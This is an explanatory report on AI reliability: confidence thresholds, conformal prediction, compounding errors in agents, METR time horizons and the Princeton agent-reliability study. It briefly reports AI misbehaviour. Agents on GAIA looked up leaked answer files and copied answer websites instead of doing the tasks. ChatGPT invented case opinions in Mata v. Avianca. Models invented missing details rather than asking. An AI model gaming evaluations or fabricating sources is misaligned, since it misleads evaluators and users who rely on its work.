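A firm can set a threshold and accept only answers with a confidence above it. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers it accepts. With no threshold, the sorted model from the ten-answer example has 100% coverage and a 30% error rate. With a threshold of 50%, it has 50% coverage and no errors. A threshold doesn't help with the flat model, because it lets through either all of the answers or none. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage and error together, because either can be improved by making the other worse.

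If the model's confidence is well calibrated, the firm can calculate the threshold from the cost of an error, using L/(1 + L). Otherwise, it has to find a threshold by testing the model on labelled cases.

Agreement between repeated answers can replace a confidence score. The experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether the two answers were consistent. If they were not, it abstained. The published scores imply these results, as percentages of all questions:

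| Model | Single answer: right | Single answer: wrong | After the agreement check: right | After the agreement check: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions instead of 93%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 47% to 25%. The check worked because many hallucinations are random, and it would have caught the three different birthdays. It is much less effective against systematic errors, and it can miss random ones when there are few plausible answers, because two attempts may give the same wrong answer. If DeepSeek-V3 is equally likely to count two or three Ds, two attempts will agree half the time, always on a wrong number.

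In a version of the same experiment, the question included the scoring rule so that a model could adjust its caution to the stakes. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the agreement check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be in the set at least 90% of the time:

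1. It collects 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. For each case it calculates a score, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, for n cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
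4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis and 10% of asthma, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. A large set shows the doctor that the model's prediction is uncertain.

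The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works, but it requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time.

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the model does worse on its images, new scores tend to be higher than old ones, and the right diagnosis falls outside the set more than 10% of the time. The sets may not look any different. The hospital would have to collect labelled cases from the new scanner and recalculate the cutoff.

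The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose nine in ten patients have common diseases. If the set contains the right answer for 95% of them and for 45% of the rest, the average is 90%. The hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, but it needs enough labelled cases of the rare diseases. The method is harder to apply to free text because nobody can list every possible answer, so developers usually apply it to a limited set of candidate answers or to the choice between answering and abstaining.

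### Invented citations in court

Court filings show what happens when people rely on fluent text without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered. We can't calculate a failure rate from the database because nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

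Legal citations fit the theory of hallucination closely. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin tells AFP that citations always have the same format, so a model can easily produce fake ones. A model can learn the format from any citation, but a case's name and number are arbitrary facts, and many cases are rarely mentioned. An invented citation therefore looks exactly like a real one. Searching a legal database before answering helps but doesn't solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that did this still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

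Asking the same kind of system to check its own work has failed repeatedly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). In a later trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. His client lost the case by default, and the court ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

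Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for checking it. On 13 November 2026 the president of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from appearing before the court for two years. The court's *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026) explains that she should have checked every reference against a source such as its database, where a quick search would have exposed many of the errors. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

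Checking whether a case exists is easy. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, has a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million citations, but it does not check whether a real case supports the argument. The Romanian lawyer had also cited genuine judgments that contradicted her submissions. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that a later court has set aside. Software that tracks later rulings can catch these outdated cases, but finding a misused case still requires reading the judgment carefully.

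## How errors build up when a system acts over many steps

An agent that works for hours builds each step on earlier ones, so a single mistake can spoil everything after it, whereas a false citation in a brief may damage only one argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical manuscripts from an internal model and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

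### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, every step has to be right, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of getting through the whole task is p^n:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and raising that rate to 99.5% extends this to 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. This is one reason agents can suddenly become useful for long tasks when their scores on short questions have barely improved.

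The model overestimates the chance of failure on tasks where some steps, such as a search that turns up nothing, don't affect the result. It also leaves out recovery from errors. A programmer who makes a typing error usually sees an error message and fixes it, and agents do the same.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Suppose the agent notices a fraction d of its mistakes, undoes each one it notices and tries that step again with the same chance of success. The step then ends up right with probability

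s = p / (1 − (1 − p) × d)

With p = 99% and d = 90%, s is about 99.9%. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes in the first place.

Retrying does not help with systematic mistakes, such as misunderstanding the task. If 20% of the agent's mistakes are systematic and it fixes 90% of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 76%. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. An unnoticed mistake can also lead to more mistakes, because the agent treats its earlier work as correct.

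*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 office, media and consulting tasks, measures how well agents recover from tool failures. It makes tools fail at random while agents are using them, for example by timing out. Its robustness score is the share of failing tool types that later returned a successful response to the agent. Agents attempted each task three times. As tool failures became more common, the share of tasks completed in at least one run (pass@3) stayed fairly stable, but the share completed in all three (pass^3) fell by up to 24 percentage points.

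The arithmetic explains much of the difference. If tool failures cut an agent's chance of success on a task from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. A developer who keeps the best of three attempts would therefore hardly notice the faulty tools.

Timeouts are also fairly easy to recover from, because the agent can see that something went wrong. It gets no such sign when a database returns last month's prices. *Claw-Eval* builds faults like that into some of its tasks but does not count them in the robustness score. Reviewers can overlook mistakes too. An ordinary language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations found by the benchmark's full grading process, which also used server logs and a record of the files as the agent left them.

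### A million steps without an error

With enough checking, a model that makes frequent mistakes can complete a very long task. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small, cheap language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves discs one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

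The researchers split the work into single moves. For each move, they gave the model the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

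If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. Suppose p is 99%:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
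| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely and adds only about one request per move. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only slightly more voting per step than long ones.

The method needs a task that someone can split in advance into small steps, each of which the model can do from a short description. Copying figures from a million standard forms meets this condition, but much professional work doesn't, because nobody knows the steps until the work is under way. Software also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle and hard for a paragraph of a report. Finally, the right answer has to be the model's most common answer at every step. If the model usually misreads one kind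 of form, voting makes that error almost certain.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents do work that can't be split up like this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as it stood in mid-2026. METR paid skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. Agents then attempted each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

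chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, T is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

*tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has b = 0.81 and gives GPT-5 a 39% chance of completing a four-hour task.

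The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR means work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. It also compares agents with people who are new to the project, such as freelance contractors, so an employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

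By mid-2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

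Models did worse on work that is hard to score, although they are improving there too. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

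### From even odds to 99%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that METR has no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, the levels that matter for work nobody reviews. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model in 2025 that would fill this gap. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task.

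1. Let h be the rate of fatal mistakes per minute of human working time. The chance of getting through t minutes is e^(−h × t), which is p^n with very short steps.
2. This chance is 50% when t = T = (ln 2)/h, so the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T).
3. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives t = T × (ln q)/(ln 0.5).

If T is the length of task an agent completes with 50% success, its horizon is 0.32 × T at 80% success and 0.0145 × T at 99%. An agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

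METR's 80% figures allow a test of the model. The 50% and 80% horizons of four systems were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-hazard prediction | | | 0.32 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | 0.25 |

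The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 uses METR's figures from February 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting the following month, so that ratio is the least reliable. All four ratios are below 0.32. Compared with what a constant hazard predicts, agents fail more often on tasks that are short relative to their 50% horizon and succeed more often on very long ones.

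This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. It may fail at a hard task within minutes but work on an easy one for hours without trouble. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would pass all six attempts on only 1.6% of the tasks and fail all six on another 1.6%.

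A firm that repeats the same few kinds of task can therefore test which ones the agent always completes, even if they are long. This doesn't work when every task is different, because the firm can't tell in advance which third a new task belongs to.

The constant-hazard model is therefore a poor guide to the 99% horizon. It puts GPT-5's at about 2 minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, fitted through GPT-5's 50% and 80% points, puts it at about 29 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure reliably. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent would score 99% if a bug made one task in a hundred impossible.

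METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, the 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by a fixed time. On Ord's model, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a lag of about six doublings, or 22 months at the current rate. On the curve for GPT-5, it is 281 times shorter, a lag of about eight doublings, or 29 months. Marcus replies that nobody has the data to show that the trend holds at 99%.

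### How firm the estimates are

The 50% horizons are rough estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Few tasks in the set were hard enough to make the model fail, so a handful of results determined where its success curve crossed 50%.

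Human completion times are another source of error. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores the attempts in which people failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without those simplifications. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

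The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate doesn't change. But the error may differ between tasks. Giving harder tasks to stronger people would distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this.

The choice of tasks has affected the estimated trend more. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The November estimate is lower still, at 3.6 months (about 110 days), and is based partly on newer tasks. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from changes in the tasks.

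Another objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters a great deal for compounding error, because an agent that breaks a test program can fix it and continue, and its measured horizon reflects that ability to recover. The same agent would have a shorter horizon in a live payments system, where some mistakes would be permanent.

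### OpenAI's record in use

Data from inside AI companies show how agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks that its researchers gave them without any human intervention. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from fitting a curve of METR's type to them, taking three and six hours as typical lengths:

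| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

These figures are also evidence against a constant hazard. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%.

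Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models (inference and serving). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

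Naam argues that such data show METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Forecasts that extend METR's trend give task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for people new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR would rate at 20 hours might then count as a two-hour task at OpenAI. That could account for most of the difference between METR's 27 hours and the 2.4 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. A three- or fourfold gap would remain in Naam's comparison at 80%, and messy work is a plausible reason for it. METR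 found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests.

The growth rate matters more than the gap, because a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October, and the table suggests the same for March to October. Over those months the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. This is weak evidence, because the calculation used only tasks far longer than 17 minutes. If it is right, agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones, whereas METR expected the two to rise together.

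OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may have changed. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improve. If 20% of the delegated tasks are clear in March and 50% in October, the success rate rises from 24% to 45%, almost exactly the reported increase. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers responded to better agents by delegating harder work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. Separating those changes from changes in delegation would require giving old and new agents the same tasks.

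People also do much of the error correction in long tasks. In OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

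Agents that fail half the time can still save a lot of work if checking is quick. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 three-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 46, and the researcher spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the 54 failures. This takes the researcher 212 hours, compared with 300 hours to do all the tasks without the agent. But if the check misses one failure in ten, about five of the 51 results the researcher accepts are wrong.

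## Whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy

Agents complete far more tasks than they did in 2024, but a higher success rate does not show whether the remaining failures have become rarer on repeated runs, easier to foresee or less harmful. In the fullest direct measurement, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded severity. They found that accuracy climbed steadily over two years while overall reliability rose only a little.

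### Fifteen agents and two benchmarks

The final version of the study, which Rabanser and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 agents built on models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Six use OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Four use Google's, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and five use Anthropic's, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7. The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6.

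The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually get right but that take several steps, such as finding a web page, reading an attached spreadsheet and doing a calculation. Each answer is a short fact that must match the official one. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer who wants, for example, to change a booking, and it passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

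Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the requests in the style of a hurried user, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, looked for broken rules and graded the harm. These tests produced twelve metrics:

| Heading | Metrics |
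|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail, when formats change and when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; mildness of the violations that occur |

The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Better calibration and better discrimination both raise the score, and the team uses it alone to represent predictability. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

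### The consistency formula and its correction

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time scores 1. At a success rate of p = 0.9 the score is 0.8² = 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. With five runs, four successes give a score of 0.36 and three give 0.04.

The preprint used a different formula, which divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. The variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), but the team used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a larger population and is K/(K − 1) times as big for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, which gave a score of −0.25. The program replaced this with 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded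 three times.

Rabanser and colleagues summarised their preprint's scores as 30% to 75%, but those scores were the shares of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. Four readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team posts its results. The corrected scores, for a somewhat different set of models, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

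The new formula errs slightly in the other direction. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

An agent that always fails a task also scores 1, so consistency can fall as agents improve. If one agent never completes a task, its successor completes it half the time, and the next model completes it every time, the consistency score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The effect appears in the tracker's results, where the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 66.5% accuracy has 0.69. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

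### What improved and what did not

Averages calculated from the tracker's scores show how the three least accurate agents compare with the three most accurate:

| | Three least accurate | Three most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 79% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 88% | 88% |
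| Tasks with no broken rule | 79% | 97% |

Calibration and safety improved most. Serious violations were rare among the newest models, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, hardly changed. Newer models did somewhat better on it in τ-bench but mostly worse in GAIA. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

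Overall reliability rose modestly on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools and a simulated database. On GAIA, where agents use the web, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Rewording a request reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. Averaged over the 15 agents, accuracy fell by 14% of its normal level when requests were reworded, 5% when formats changed and 3% when tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does little harm in τ-bench because few actions are valid there, but in GAIA it can lead the agent to a different web search and spoil every later step.

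That comparison is less fair than it looks, because the fault test was mild. The program triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls but retried each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the published code, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls ended in a failure that the agent had to deal with. The rewordings came from GPT-4o and sometimes changed the question. One published example changed "the most recent census data" to "recent census data". Part of the 14% may therefore come from altered tasks.

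Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The team attributes this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a problem, which makes their runs vary more. The formula may also contribute, since a small model that fails the same tasks every time gets a perfect consistency score on them. But in the simulated business tasks of Li, Ko and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was far more consistent than the much smaller Qwen model.

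### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability scores have little room to rise because even the worst agent gets 0.69. Most agents already score close to 1 for handling tool failures and changed formats, which together make up two ninths of the overall score. Another two ninths depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and spends the same amount each time, which matters to an auditor or a budget holder but perhaps not to someone who only wants the right answer.

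Reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less when we compare how far each is from perfect instead of comparing the scores themselves. From the lowest score to the highest, the failure rate falls from 83.3% to 20%, a factor of 4.2, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Rabanser and colleagues have reason to accept this measure, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. For the same reason, they reject a straight-line forecast from their own data, under which agents would be perfectly reliable within three years.

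The scoring also makes reliability look better than it is, because calibration depends on accuracy even though the metrics are supposed to be independent of it. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every task gets a calibration score of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 at 30% accuracy and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 at 80% accuracy, though it is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Its Brier score rises from 0.37 to 0.82. Real agents are not that crude (Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA), but the pattern is close to the one in the table. Predictability accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the three least and three most accurate agents. If much of that difference just reflects accuracy, reliability has improved on its own even less than the study reports.

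Another weakness of the comparison over time is that the models ran with different amounts of randomness. To remove random variation, the team set the temperature, which controls how freely a model varies its choice of tokens, to zero. Reasoning models, most of which are newer, don't offer that setting, so they ran with their normal randomness. This could have made newer models look less consistent than they would under equal conditions. Running at zero temperature may also have given older models higher scores than users would see in practice.

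An open review on the site PREreview praises the study but objects that equal weights suit few real uses, that an AI judge of harm must itself be tested, and that the twelve metrics may overlap. It also notes that neither benchmark covers medicine, law or finance in depth. The benchmarks are also small. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points. The two benchmarks give different results for discrimination, so a third might well differ from both.

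### The leaked answers

The original GAIA results had a separate problem, which was that each task came with a file containing the correct answer, in a folder the agent could open. Agents could also tell from folder names that the questions came from GAIA, and in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. Princeton removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common websites that had copies. Its audit also found faults that had lowered agents' scores, including a missing piece of software that made them fail every task with an Excel file.

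These flaws could distort the measurements of both accuracy and reliability. An agent that looks up a leaked answer succeeds without doing the task and will probably succeed again on the next run, so leaks can raise both accuracy and consistency. The Excel fault lowered accuracy but raised consistency, because the agents failed those tasks every time. More capable agents are presumably better at finding leaked answers, which would have exaggerated the growth in accuracy. The final version, with these repairs and newer models, shows the same general pattern, so the leaks are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

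### Evidence from other measurements

METR reports that the 80% and 50% time horizons have grown at similar rates, which seems to contradict the Princeton result. Marcus, who criticizes the 50% standard, agrees that the 80% graph has the same general shape. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, each doubling of the horizon cuts the failure rate on much shorter tasks by about 43%. That is a large gain in reliability for a user whose kind of task stays the same.

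The two results are compatible because METR counts how often agents fail, while the Princeton metrics mostly describe how they fail. An agent can succeed on many more tasks and still give no useful warning before it fails at the others. A firm that wants fewer failures should therefore look at success rates, ideally over repeated runs, and a firm that wants to pass risky cases to a person needs good discrimination. OpenAI's record of its own research work is less encouraging than METR's trend, since it implies much slower growth at 80% success than at 50%.

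People are not perfectly reliable on long tasks either. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the length of the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the measure is very sensitive to small improvements in the model. Success falls with task length for both people and models, and if the two curves cross at a shallow angle, a slight rise in the model's curve moves the crossing point a long way.

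Independent benchmarks confirm that reliability is low, but most measure it at only one point in time, so they don't show whether it has risen. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a June 2026 essay in Arachne Mag, collects ten of them. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of attempts and passed all four attempts on about 21% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so most of its successes came from tasks it could do dependably. On TaxBench, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 78% and passed all five attempts on 29% of tasks. The 29% matches 0.78⁵, the result expected if every task were equally hard. That is unusual, and someone may have calculated the figure from the average instead of measuring it.

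Another benchmark in the essay removes information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent asks for it. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when they had complete information, but 4% to 24% when information was missing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, cites a study with a similar result, in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking. It also reports real progress in short web tasks and narrow coding work, and concludes that adding software around a model does not always make it more reliable. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026) tests ten models on long tasks and likewise argues for measuring reliability alongside capability. None of this work repeats the Princeton comparison on the models of late 2026.

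### Whether training for consistency would work

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because companies trained models for them, and that consistency and discrimination lagged for lack of such training. They can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret, and they leave training for reliability to future work. Smaller experiments make the idea plausible. Further training restored good calibration in a small Qwen model, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can turn a model that sometimes succeeds into one that usually does.

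Making an agent more consistent may make its behavior less varied, as can happen in reinforcement learning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent tries different strategies during development and then follows one fixed plan in use. Testing this would require training two versions of the same agent, one for accuracy alone and one for both accuracy and consistency, and comparing them on tasks that neither was trained on.

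## What the record shows in driving, medicine, weather forecasting and online agents

The Princeton study tested agents on simulated customers and research questions, but driverless taxis, medical software, hurricane models and web agents have records from real use or from trials with real people. These records include what harm failures caused and who noticed the failures. They vary in quality. Breast screening has a randomised trial and hurricane forecasting has a public scorecard, but much of the evidence on web agents is one company's account of what went wrong.

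### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has published a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
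| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Crashes at intersections account for almost half of the difference, with 15 instead of an expected 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169.

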